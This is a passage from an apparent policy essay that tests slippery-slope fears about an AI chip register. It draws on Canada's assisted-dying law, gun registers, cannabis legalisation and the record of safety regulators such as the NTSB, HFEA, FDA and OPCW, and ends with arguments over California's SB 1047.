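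Anyone who predicted in 2016 that the requirement would fall within ten years was right. The causal link is also unusually clear, because Parliament changed the law in response to a ruling on it. But *Carter* had never required that the patient be dying. Parliament added that limit, and the Quebec court removed it. So the case shows that legislators may be unable to keep a law narrower than the ruling that made them pass it, which is different from a limit eroding gradually.

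Mental illness fits the slippery-slope argument better. In *Carter*, the government cited Belgian cases as a warning, and the Supreme Court replied that euthanasia for minors or people with psychiatric disorders would fall outside the terms of its ruling. Fifteen months later, Alberta's Court of Appeal held that people with psychiatric conditions could qualify under those terms. Parliament excluded mental illness in 2021 but set the exclusion to expire in March 2023.

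Parliament then slowed the slide by postponing the expiry to 2024 and again to 2027, because it was not convinced the health system was ready. In June 2026 the committee recommended keeping the exclusion indefinitely, and in October the government agreed. CityNews' *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID* (2026) quotes the justice minister, Sean Fraser, on the "lack of consensus" among doctors about which mental illnesses are irremediable. He also worried that people who could not get psychiatric care might choose to die instead.

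Canada's limit on assisted dying had an expiry date, so wider rules would have taken effect unless Parliament voted to stop them. Parliament had to act in 2023 and 2024 to keep the limit in place. A statute that protects small chip owners only until a fixed date could expire in the same way. If the chip register itself had to be renewed regularly, it would lapse by default.

Canada may still widen the law in another way. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026), the bill that would make the exclusion permanent would also permit advance requests in provinces that legislate for them. A person with dementia, for instance, could ask for an assisted death before losing the capacity to consent. This would count as B if B means killing without consent at the time, but not if it means killing without any request. If a prediction didn't specify which definition it used, people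 on both sides could claim to have been right.

Combining the two changes also makes the vote harder to interpret. The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reports that members sent the bill to committee by 225 votes to 89, with nearly 40 Conservatives in favour. The Conservatives supported the exclusion but wanted more time to study advance requests. Members were under pressure to accept both changes because the scheduled widening would go ahead unless the bill passed both houses before 17 March 2027.

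Some provinces have narrowed access. In 2023, Quebec barred assisted dying for mental disorders other than neurocognitive ones such as dementia. In May 2026, Alberta passed a law, not yet in force, that would restrict assisted dying to people likely to die within 12 months. Boston 25 News' *Canada to indefinitely bar assisted dying* (2026) reports that Alberta's law would also bar advance requests, which Quebec allows.

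A legislature can also overturn a whole law. In 1996 Australia's Northern Territory brought in the world's first law that let doctors end a patient's life on request. The federal parliament overturned it nine months later, after four people had used it.

Court rulings best explain the difference between Oregon and Canada. In 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected two claims to a constitutional right to assisted dying, one of them based on equal treatment. After that, nobody could use the US Constitution to make Oregon include more patients, whereas Canadian patients used their constitution to widen eligibility in Canada. This comparison covers only two places, which differ in other ways, including their health systems, but it suggests that the equality slope is much steeper where judges treat A as a right.

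### More deaths under the same rules

Most of the rise in assisted deaths in Canada, which people often cite as proof of the slope, came from people who met the original requirement of being close to a natural death. According to Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025), assisted deaths rose from 5,461 in 2019 to 16,499 in 2024, when they made up 5.1% of all deaths. Of the people who died this way in 2024, 732 were not close to a natural death, so the wider criteria of 2021 account directly for less than 7% of the increase since 2019.

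Some of that growth may still be an indirect effect of the 2021 law, which also removed a ten-day waiting period for patients close to death. Doctors may also have become more willing to call a death foreseeable. However, growth in the total has slowed, from 36.8% in 2020 to 6.9% in 2024. Health Canada thinks the number is starting to level off but says it needs several more years of data to be sure.

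Use of assisted dying has also grown in Oregon, from 16 deaths in 1998 to 376 in 2024 (about 1% of deaths in the state), with almost no change in who qualifies. Someone who thinks every assisted death is wrong has good reason to count this growth as harm, but they object to the first step, legalizing assisted dying at all. The growth doesn't support the fear of someone who accepts assisted dying for the terminally ill but worries about what it will lead to.

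Canada's figures cover only the cases that doctors and officials report, so they can't be used to tell whether doctors kill patients without a request. Canada would need anonymous surveys like those in the Netherlands to find out.

### Gun registers and confiscation

A gun register is more like a chip register than an assisted-dying law is, because both registers give the state information about what people own. In theory, a gun register also makes confiscation easier. Governments with registers have sometimes confiscated guns, but not always, and other governments have confiscated them without a full register.

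| Place | What the government had registered | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Rifles and shotguns, from 1967 | The city banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1991 |
| Great Britain | Handguns, from 1920 | Parliament banned nearly all handguns in 1997 and compensated owners |
| Australia | Rifles and shotguns in some states but not others | A compulsory buyback in 1996–97 took about 650,000 guns |
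| New Zealand | Handguns and some military-style rifles | A compulsory buyback in 2019 took about 56,000 guns |
| Canada | All rifles and shotguns, until Parliament abolished the register in 2012 | The government banned about 1,500 models in 2020 |
| Germany | Most guns, since the 1970s | No general confiscation |
| United States (federal) | Machine guns, since 1934 | A ban on new ones for private buyers in 1986, but existing owners kept theirs |

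The police in New York used the register to enforce the 1991 ban. They wrote to registered owners and told them to hand in their rifles, disable them or take them out of the city, which they could not have done without a list. But the ban came 24 years after the register in New York and 77 years after it in Britain, so neither case would meet the engineer's ten-year limit.

Mass shootings seem to have done more than registers to bring about confiscation. Britain acted after a man killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, and Australia after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur. New Zealand had stopped registering ordinary rifles in 1983. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, and parliament banned most semi-automatic guns within a month. It then passed a law creating a full register, which opened in 2023. Confiscation therefore came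 before the full register, the reverse of the predicted order.

This means the chance of confiscation without a register was far from zero, which limits how much a register could add to the probability of B. The lack of a register did make confiscation less thorough. Nobody knew how many of the banned guns existed in New Zealand. Estimates ran from about 56,000 to 173,000, so the 56,000 guns collected could have been nearly all of them or only a third. A register probably affects how completely a government can confiscate guns more than whether it tries.

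Germany is a useful comparison because it had both a register and mass shootings. Gunmen killed 16 people at a school in Erfurt in 2002 and 15 in and around Winnenden in 2009. The government did not confiscate guns in general, and Germans still legally own about five million. But it tightened the rules, and officials may now visit registered owners without notice to check how they store their guns. An objector would have been right to predict more intrusive inspection, but not confiscation.

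### Canada's register after its abolition

A 1995 Canadian law required owners to register their rifles and shotguns, and many of them warned that confiscation would follow. Volokh mentions that an onerous register could lead to confiscation by discouraging people from buying guns, which would leave fewer owners to vote against the next restriction. In Canada, the register helped to unite gun owners instead. The gun-control programme also cost about C$1 billion, compared with a promised net cost of C$2 million. The Conservative Party campaigned against the register, abolished it in 2012 and had almost all the records destroyed.

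That ended the first step, but the feared one still followed. In April 2020 a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia. Within two weeks, a Liberal government banned about 1,500 models of what it called assault-style firearms, and it later added hundreds more. It did this by executive order under existing law, without a new vote in Parliament.

However, destroying the records made the ban harder to carry out. The government had a list of owners for some of the banned guns, such as the AR-15, because a separate register covered them, but it had no list for many others. Its compulsory buyback did not open to individual owners across the country until 2026, six years after the ban. Political disputes and arguments with the provinces also held it up, so we can't say how much of the delay came from the missing records. Whatever the cause, voters had two general elections in those six years at which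 they could have chosen a party that opposed the ban.

The engineer could take this as a reason to support a chip register whose records the agency must delete if the legislature ends the register. Deletion would slow down a determined government, though it would not stop one.

### A register in hostile hands

The buybacks do not test her fear that officials will use a register to go after people they dislike. These governments took the banned types of gun from everyone who owned them, under public laws and usually with compensation.

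A much worse example comes from Germany. In 1931, during a wave of political violence, the government allowed local authorities to register guns. The Nazis took power two years later and inherited the records. In 1938 the police disarmed the country's Jews shortly before and during the November pogrom. This is a clear case of repurposing, and it happened within ten years. Historians dispute how much the records mattered, since a police state could have searched Jewish homes anyway. The repurposing also required the collapse of a democracy, after which almost any government list becomes dangerous. The risk isn't negligible, but most of it comes from the collapse, which refusing a register would do little to prevent.

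### From medical cannabis to general legalisation

In 1996 California became the first American state to legalise cannabis for medical use. Barry McCaffrey, the head of federal drug policy, warned that the campaign was really aimed at general legalisation. Twenty years later, Californians voted for that too. By 2025 about 40 states allowed medical use, and 24 of them had also legalised recreational use. None of the other ten had. On the simple comparison,

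$$\frac{24}{40}-\frac{0}{10}=60\text{ percentage points.}$$

The 60-point difference almost certainly overstates the effect of the medical laws, though it does fit McCaffrey's forecast. States with liberal voters were more likely to pass both kinds of law. National support for legal cannabis also rose from 25% in 1995 to about two-thirds by the early 2020s, according to Gallup, so some states would have legalised it even without medical laws.

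The timing is some evidence for a national cause. California took 20 years to get from medical to recreational cannabis, but Missouri took only four, from 2018 to 2022. If people mainly changed their minds by living with medical cannabis in their own state, Missouri should have needed about as long as California. The shorter gap suggests that voters were following a national trend or had learned from other states. Learning from other states would still be a slope, but refusing medical cannabis in Missouri would have done little to prevent it.

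The medical cannabis laws probably contributed to recreational legalization. They created shops, growers and regulators, which made a recreational market cheaper to set up and less alarming. They also created companies that could fund the next campaign. Yet many voters still distinguished medical from recreational use. Oklahoma approved medical cannabis in 2018 and rejected recreational use by a wide margin in 2023. In Florida, a recreational measure won about 56% of the vote in 2024 but failed because the state constitution requires 60%.

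The sequence is less regular abroad. Uruguay legalised cannabis for general sale in 2013 without first running a medical programme. Thailand allowed medical use in 2019 and removed cannabis from its list of banned narcotics in 2022, then went back to requiring a prescription in 2025.

### Oregon's reversal

Oregon went further than any other state. It allowed medical cannabis in 1998 and recreational cannabis in 2014. In November 2020, 58% of voters approved Measure 110, which made possessing small amounts of drugs such as heroin and methamphetamine punishable by a $100 fine instead of criminal penalties. People could avoid the fine by calling a hotline for a health screening. The measure also directed cannabis taxes to treatment.

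Oregon's decriminalization of drug possession in 2021 led to neither of the next steps a slippery-slope theorist might have expected, which were legal sales in Oregon and similar measures in other states. Public support collapsed. Few people called the hotline, the treatment money arrived slowly, and drug use became more visible on the streets of Portland. In March 2024 the legislature voted by large majorities to make possession a crime again, effective that September.

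Opponents also blamed Oregon's drug decriminalization for a rise in overdose deaths. Researchers disagree about whether it was responsible, because fentanyl, a very potent opioid, spread through the state at about the same time. The public may therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the policy. AI safety powers could also be wrongly blamed or credited. For example, a chip register could lose support because of a disaster it had no power to prevent.

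The legislature reversed only one step and left its recreational cannabis law unchanged. Returning to the old rules was also fairly easy, since the police, courts and jails that had enforced them were still there. Portugal shows that a government can stop without reversing earlier changes. It ended criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug in 2001, and it has never legalised the sale of heroin or cocaine.

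### From personal liberty to state power

A chip register gives the state a power over people, unlike assisted dying and cannabis laws, which let people do things the state used to forbid. We should therefore be cautious about using the record of those laws to predict what a register would lead to.

The biggest difference between Canada's euthanasia law and a register of AI chips is that Canadian patients used their constitutional rights to expand access, while chip owners would use theirs to resist permits. A court that treated computing as a form of speech would make it harder to move from a register to permits, so judges would probably do less to expand a register than they did to expand euthanasia in Canada.

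Repeal also works differently. People who use a new legal freedom will fight to keep it, and businesses may grow up to serve them. A register mostly annoys the people on it, as Canada's did, which gives them a reason to campaign for its abolition. But the officials who run it have reasons to defend it, and so may established companies if it keeps out smaller rivals.

Another difference is that a rise in requests for assisted death reflects what patients want, whereas a rise in searches of a register reflects what officials want. People outside the agency may never see the search figures. Doctors answered the Dutch surveys because the researchers protected their anonymity, but no comparable survey asks officials how often they misuse a database.

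The evidence about how people treat distinctions does carry over to AI safety powers. Americans in many states accepted medical cannabis and then recreational cannabis, while voters in others stopped at medical. The Canadian Supreme Court said its ruling did not cover a group of patients, and within 15 months a lower court had included them. Voters' attitudes and judges' reasoning could work in much the same way whether a law widens liberty or power. The gun cases are better evidence about lists and confiscation, but they are few, and people remember them partly because they were dramatic.

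| Prediction | Outcome | Likely mechanism | Strength of the causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal euthanasia leads doctors to kill more adults without a request | No rise in the Dutch or Belgian surveys | None needed | Fairly strong evidence against the prediction, weakened by the growth of deep sedation |
| Euthanasia for Dutch adults leads to the same for newborns and young children | Happened, for a few patients a year | The duty to relieve suffering also covers patients who cannot ask | Moderate, since some doctors were already doing it |
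| Oregon's assisted dying spreads to people who are not dying | Has not happened in almost 30 years | No constitutional right for patients to invoke | Strong evidence that the slide is not inevitable |
| Canada's assisted dying spreads to people who are not dying | Happened in 2021, five years after the first law | Court rulings on rights and equal treatment | Strong, though the 2015 ruling was already that wide |
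| Canada's assisted dying spreads to people with only a mental illness | Due in 2023, postponed twice; the government now wants to cancel it | Equal treatment, then doctors' disagreement | Moderate for the slide towards it |
| Gun registers lead to confiscation | Happened in New York and Britain after decades; also happened in Australia and New Zealand without full registers | Lower costs, set in motion by mass shootings | Weak on whether governments confiscate, better on how thoroughly |
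| Medical cannabis leads to general legalisation | Happened in 24 of about 40 American states | Familiarity, a new industry and a national change in opinion | Weak to moderate, because opinion drove both steps |
| Decriminalising drugs in Oregon leads to wider decriminalisation | Reversed in 2024 | Backlash against a policy that seemed to fail | Strong evidence that voters and legislators can turn back |

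## Safety regulators that kept to their mandates

The votes on euthanasia, guns and cannabis show what legislators and the public do after a first step. Existing safety regulators, several of which have held their powers for decades, are a better guide to how officials running a chip register would behave.

A regulator has kept to its mandate if its officials have used its powers only for purposes related to the one that justified them, and if a legislature (or, for an international body, the member states) openly voted for any expansion of those powers. Such a regulator can still be part of a slippery slope. If Congress passes a law that turns the chip register into a permit system, what the engineer feared has happened even though the agency has kept to its mandate.

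### An investigator that cannot give orders

Congress set up the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to find out why planes, trains and ships crash. The board was at first part of the Department of Transportation, which writes safety rules and runs air traffic control, so the department could be partly at fault for an accident the board was investigating. In 1974 Congress made the board independent, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*.

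The board publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules, fine an airline or ground a plane. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages and restricts the release of cockpit recordings. An official who wanted to ruin an airline would gain little from controlling the board, apart from the embarrassment a critical report can cause.

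State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives* reports that the board's staff grew from 185 to 430 in its first 50 years. In 1996, Congress also made the board responsible for coordinating help for the families of air crash victims. Another extension of its work didn't require a vote by legislators. The board has investigated commercial space accidents for more than 30 years, relying partly on a catch-all clause about other serious transport accidents. A rocket failure is similar enough to a plane crash that this extension seems harmless.

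An AI incident-reporting law could copy this design. Developers would report to an office that has no say over licences, and nobody could use the reports against them in other proceedings. The board's independence is a weaker safeguard than its lack of power. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, whose term had not ended. A president who can replace members can influence what the board investigates, but the board still has no power to shut a company down.

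### A number and an adjective

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has much stronger powers. It licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, and working without a licence is a crime. A 1990 Act forbids researchers to keep a human embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak (the first sign of the body's axis), whichever comes first. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Mary Warnock, who chaired the inquiry that proposed the limit, on why it should be a fixed number of days: "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

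The limit has not moved since, but it has been under real pressure for only about ten years. IBTimes UK's *UK Scientists Advocate for Comprehensive Review of 14-Day Rule on Embryo Research* points out that the limit was largely theoretical in 1990. Nobody could keep an embryo alive for 14 days then, and researchers first came close in 2016.

Under that pressure, the HFEA asked for a new law instead of reinterpreting the old one. It has recommended to the government that the law allow embryo research beyond 14 days. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, accepted in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* that scientific possibility is not a sufficient reason to change the law. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, began its own review in early 2025 to inform changes to the legislation, according to its *Reviewing the 14-day rule for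 human embryo research*.

The same authority behaved differently where the Act was vague. In 2001 it agreed in principle that a couple could have embryos tested to find a tissue match for their sick son. The Act had no rule on tissue matching, but it allowed tests of whether an embryo was "suitable" to place in a woman. A campaigner sued, and in 2005 the country's highest court sided with the authority. Parliament wrote the practice into law only in 2008, so the authority failed the second condition for several years.

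The comparison is unusually clean because the same officials were applying the same statute. They interpreted the adjective more broadly but left the number alone, which seems to support the engineer's wish for a numerical chip threshold. However, Thompson also asked for "greater flexibility" in the law, and Right To Life UK's *HFEA propose removal of 14-day limit for experimenting on human embryos* objects that the authority's reform proposals would extend its own powers. Flexibility may well be good for science, but it also lets officials use their own judgment where the law had set a number.

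### Rules that loosened

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. They often used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared that the work might cause an epidemic. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* traces the first call for caution to a 1973 meeting of the scientists themselves. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976.

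The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research at first bound only NIH-funded researchers. Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Bills to extend them to private industry failed. By 1978 officials had found the original rules unnecessarily restrictive. They made a major revision that December and then revised the rules about every three months. By the early 1980s, most experiments faced few restrictions.

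Even in this successful case, the original 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, so a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. The whole episode probably delayed research by no more than two or three years. Still, anyone drafting an AI safety power could avoid this mistake by including in each rule a procedure for relaxing it.

An AI regulator would find it harder to get comparable evidence. The committee could learn something about the next experiment from thousands of harmless ones with similar bacteria. A regulator can infer less about a new frontier model from its predecessor's good behavior, because the new model may have abilities the earlier one lacked. The regulator might therefore have good reason to keep its rules tight for longer, and the engineer would find it hard to distinguish this caution from a reluctance to give up power.

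During the 1980s, the committee that oversaw the guidelines also began reviewing trials of human gene therapy, which no statute required it to do. Morgan, in *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role*, described how the technology had developed beyond the panel's charter while other agencies took on oversight. One of them, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviewed the same trials. The NIH then began to scale back its reviews. According to its notice in the Federal Register (1996), it introduced quicker written reviews for single patients in 1993 and for low-risk categories of trial a year later. It eventually stopped reviewing individual trials.

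### Inspectors who began to assign blame

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and checks that governments have destroyed their chemical weapons. Its strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which lets one member state demand a search of any site in another at short notice. The treaty took effect in 1997, but no member had used this power by 2020, when *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called it "uncharted territory". Such a power can go unused for decades because every government that could invoke it fears being inspected next.

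The OPCW's role did grow in Syria. From 2014 it sent a mission that could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A joint team with the United Nations took on the job of identifying the perpetrators in 2015, and blamed the Syrian government for four of the six attacks it investigated. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* reports that Russia then vetoed the team's renewal. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to create their own team to identify perpetrators, by 82 to 24 according to Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons*.

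Whether the treaty allowed this is disputed. Russia and China wanted a group of experts to consider the question, but lost the vote 82 to 30. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* argues that nothing in the treaty forbade assigning blame, and that one annex requires inspectors to report anything that might identify a weapon's origin. That is a good argument for including such evidence in a report, but a weaker one for a permanent team. The majority relied on its interpretation of the treaty and could not have passed a formal amendment, which a single opposing vote would have defeated.

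The OPCW meets both conditions because the vote was public and the new task served the treaty's purpose. Becker-Jakob (2019), in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, judged the team a step in the right direction that had drawbacks, and SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, wrote of unprecedented stresses on the organisation that year. A state that joins an AI treaty on the understanding that inspectors will only count chips should expect them to be given new tasks in the same way. Open voting would prevent the inspectors' role from growing in secret, but the state could still be outvoted.

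### The FDA, tobacco and a contraceptive

The FDA had said since its creation that it had no authority over tobacco. In 1996 it claimed that authority, arguing that nicotine is a drug and cigarettes are devices for delivering it. The restrictions it proposed were aimed at protecting minors, but its legal claim also covered cigarettes sold to adults.

In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the agency could not regulate cigarettes under the drug laws. The majority reasoned that those laws would require the agency to ban cigarettes as unsafe, which Congress had not wanted. Congress had instead spent 35 years passing separate tobacco laws, such as those on warning labels. Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes that Congress gave the agency explicit authority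 in 2009. The ruling had forced the agency to get this power from Congress. Congress also forbade a complete ban on cigarettes, a limit that the agency's own theory had lacked.

The FDA's authority over medicines grew through legislation, which should worry someone who fears a slippery slope more than an agency exceeding its mandate would. AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration* explains that the 1906 law let officials police only what labels said, and that later laws extended their authority to the products themselves because labelling rules had not protected the public. From 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, companies had to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug. From 1962, they needed the agency's approval. The move from policing labels to requiring approval took 56 years, legislators voted for every step, and most people think the approval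 requirement was a good idea.

The FDA's worst breach of its mandate involved a medicine that clearly fell within its authority. In 2003 a company asked to sell Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. The FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour and its scientific staff agreed, but the agency refused, then delayed for two more years before allowing sales to adults. One senior official resigned in protest, and in 2009 a federal judge found that political pressure, including from the White House, had influenced the decisions.

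Someone might fear this kind of repurposing from an AI agency with power to block a release. The officials here did it without stretching the statute, by leaving an application undecided and calling the delay caution. It took a lawsuit to establish what had happened.

### A register that became a permit system

In 1995 an American microbiologist named Larry Wayne Harris bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail. There was no federal requirement to report such transfers, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *History of FSAP* (2023), so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misrepresenting why he wanted the bacteria. Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring laboratories that shipped or received certain dangerous pathogens to register.

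In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The Patriot Act then barred certain people from having listed pathogens. A 2002 law went much further. According to CDC's *About the Federal Select Agent Program*, it gave officials authority over who could possess, use and transfer the pathogens, and how and where they could do so. Scientists now need a background check to work with these pathogens.

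The registration requirement became a permit requirement in six years, well within the engineer's ten-year limit. This is the closest case here to what she feared. How much the register contributed is less clear. A frightened Congress would probably have required permits in 2002 even without a register, much as New Zealand banned guns it had never listed. But the register gave Congress an office, a list of pathogens and some of the laboratories to start from, which made the 2002 law easier to write and carry out.

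The programme then stopped growing, and the number of registered organisations fell from 247 in 2019 to 230 in 2024. Officials review the list of pathogens at least every two years and can remove entries as well as add them. Scientists have complained about the burden, though The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review* found their complaints so varied that agreement on changes looked unlikely. The permits did not spread to ordinary laboratories, the equivalent of the small clusters that the engineer fears will be regulated.

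### Testing the explanations

| Body | Strongest tool | Who could push back | Growth without a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Published findings | Airlines, manufacturers, other agencies | Space accidents |
| HFEA | Refusing a licence | Clinics, researchers, campaigners | Tissue matching, upheld in court |
| NIH committee | Loss of federal grants | Universities, later the FDA | Gene therapy, later given up |
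| OPCW | Inspection and public blame | Member states | Naming perpetrators, by majority vote |
| FDA | Blocking a product | Drug and tobacco companies | Tobacco, stopped in court |
| Select-agent programme | Criminal penalties | Scattered laboratories | Changes to the list, as the law allows |

The regulators in this table often extended their powers to related subjects, such as from planes to rockets or from bacteria to gene therapy, but the only known use for an unrelated purpose is Plan B. One reason for restraint, according to the political scientist James Q. Wilson, is that agencies value autonomy and a clear sense of mission more than size. The blogger davekasten, reviewing Wilson's *Bureaucracy*, explains that an agency may fight an offer of more power if it comes with a different mission. The Kirkus review of *The Investigators* mentions Wilson's best-known example, J. Edgar Hoover,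 who kept the FBI away from drug cases because he didn't want his agents exposed to temptation.

While Hoover was refusing drug cases, the FBI was bugging Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and trying to break up political groups Hoover disliked, so his example offers little reassurance. An agency that guards its autonomy will turn down work that might embarrass it, but it may also resist outside scrutiny that could expose its misconduct. Wilson's point is relevant to whether an AI agency would ask to regulate social media, but has little bearing on whether the agency's head would search the register for a critic.

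Safety regulators also seem to keep to their mandates mainly when they have enough to do. The NIH committee, for example, took up gene therapy as its original work was shrinking.

Professional culture produced dissent that helped expose the Plan B delay, but it did not prevent the delay. The presence of a rival agency can lead a regulator either to give up authority or to claim more. The FDA's presence made it easier for the NIH to give up gene therapy. But Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, studied four technologies, including gene therapy and human cloning, and concluded that the FDA is most likely to claim a new field when its reputation is at stake, which can happen when news of serious harm appears or a rival regulator tries to establish its own authority. If two agencies could plausibly oversee AI models, each might claim more authority than it would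 have claimed alone.

Tobacco companies had the money and a strong reason to sue, but laboratories working on plague had neither, and few politicians would have defended them in 2002. Frontier developers resemble the tobacco companies in this respect, while a university with a small cluster is more like the laboratories. Even when someone sues, courts have ruled both for and against regulators. They stopped the FDA from regulating tobacco but upheld the HFEA's authority to license tissue matching. In 2025 a federal judge in Texas also struck down an FDA rule on laboratory-developed tests, another technology Maor had studied.

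Narrow tools are the best explanation for why some safety regulators kept to their mandates. The NTSB has had political appointees, public attention and a vague clause in its statute, but its tools are too limited for anyone to do much with it. The FDA had skilled staff, outside advisers and court oversight, and political delay still kept a lawful product off the shelves for years.

### How often agencies expand

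These six bodies were hand-picked, most of them because they are known for restraint, so they can't be used to estimate how often safety regulators keep to their mandates. Even if they had been a random sample, with one of the six using its powers for an unrelated purpose, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such use would run from 0.4% to 64%. Some misuse may also have stayed hidden. The cases show only that a safety regulator can hold real powers for decades without using them for other purposes.

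More than 99% of the major US federal laws passed between 1947 and 2016 gave agencies some authority to make policy, and the federal rulebook has nearly tripled in length since 1970. But neither figure shows whether agencies exceeded their mandates. The rulebook may have grown because Congress asked for more rules or because old rules became more detailed.

In *A Theory of International Organization*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) examined 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. They distinguish bodies created for a specific task, whose treaties spell out their purpose, from general-purpose bodies such as the European Union, whose treaty allows it to take up problems that nobody foresaw. They argue that this basic design tends to last. An AI inspectorate with a precise treaty would belong to the first group, which is some reason to expect it to keep to its mandate.

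However, an organisation's formal mandate does not always show what it does. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, used the text of 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations to measure what their staff do. The formal responsibilities of the World Health Organization and UNESCO have barely changed for decades, but the advertisements show their work shifting from year to year. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body most often suggested as a model for AI inspections, only about 60% of the work concerned energy, and the rest included health and agriculture. Some of this work seems harmless, such as helping farmers to breed seeds with radiation, but the agency's formal classification does not show it.

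Liu then tested when organisations take up new subjects. Liu defined each organisation's lead state as the member with the largest economy, and measured that state's interest in a subject mainly from its speeches at the United Nations. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, organisations whose lead state had become more interested in AI increased the share of their work on AI and telecommunications by about 24 percentage points, compared with organisations in distant fields. Those whose lead state had not become more interested showed no clear change. Climate work followed the same pattern after the Paris negotiations of 2015, with a rise of about 14 points.

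The AI estimate calls for caution. AI made up well under 1% of the work across all the advertisements, so most of the increase must be in telecommunications. Liu also classed the United States and China as uninterested in global AI governance, even though their speeches mentioned AI. That choice is defensible, but it affects how the organisations are grouped. Job advertisements also show only what an organisation works on, not whether it has coerced anyone.

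In the year after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, development organisations led by the United States also cut the climate share of their new jobs by about 26 percentage points relative to those led by other countries. Across all US-led organisations, the fall was about nine points and not statistically significant. This fits badly with Hanson's claim that agencies slowly expand even when nothing around them changes.

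Staff usually seem to have acted first, without orders. Climate money earmarked by donors did not predict more climate work the following year, and former IMF leaders told Liu that in quiet times the fund's management "need to look for other things to do". But they chose areas that already interested their most powerful member. Liu suggests that domestic agencies may behave the same way. If they do, the engineer should worry less about the register growing by itself and more about officials who anticipate what a president wants from it.

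## Slippery-slope claims in the fights over frontier AI laws

People have been predicting where AI laws will lead since at least 2024, so we can begin to check some of their predictions. The record is short, and several of the laws are less than a year old, but it concerns the powers that worry the engineer. It also involves political momentum and shifts of political power, two of Volokh's mechanisms that the older cases barely tested.

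### How one law can strengthen the campaign for the next

Legislators often don't know how strong a movement is, so they judge partly by whether it has been winning. Suppose a member of Congress dislikes compute permits but doesn't want to lose her seat over them. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI safety campaign is strong enough to hurt her. A strong campaign would get a chip register passed 70% of the time, and a weak one 30% of the time. If the register passes, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to

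$$\frac{0.7\times 0.4}{0.7\times 0.4+0.3\times 0.6}\approx 0.61.$$

She may now vote for permits even though she likes them no more than before. If the register fails, her estimate falls to 22%. Donors and volunteers make similar estimates, so the engineer might oppose the register simply to deny the campaign a win.

A win creates more momentum when it was harder to get. If a strong campaign would have passed the register 90% of the time and a weak one 80%, the member's estimate that the campaign is strong rises only from 40% to 43%. She therefore learns very little from the passage of a modest bill that most of the industry accepts.

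A law can also change who has influence. An audit law creates work for auditing firms, which will earn more if the next law requires more audits. A licensing office employs officials who want to keep their budget. Developers that have already paid to comply may want their rivals to bear the same costs. These groups bring new money and lobbyists to the next vote, so they can affect it without changing anyone's mind about AI.

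Regulation can also increase its opponents' influence, as Canada's gun register did by uniting gun owners. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's frontier AI bill.

### The office that California never opened

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. An early version created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to receive developers' safety certificates. That spring Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House, predicted in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that such an office would be drawn into other matters.

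Ball assumed that over 10 to 20 years AI would threaten the incomes of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups would pressure regulators. He then imagined a future in which the predicted catastrophes do not happen, so the Division's staff have little to do except file paperwork. Meanwhile, parents begin using AI to teach their children at home. Public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask whether the models are biased or follow the state curriculum.

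The Division has no authority over schools, but it has expertise in the models and a budget to protect. So it re-examines a developer's safety certificate, decides that the assurances are inadequate, and sends a letter or supports a lawsuit. The next year, grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers. Ball also pointed to a clause that would make this easier by letting the Division change, at will, the amount of computing that brought a fine-tuned model (an existing model given further training) under the law. He saw no reason it could not set the threshold low enough to cover almost any model used in education.

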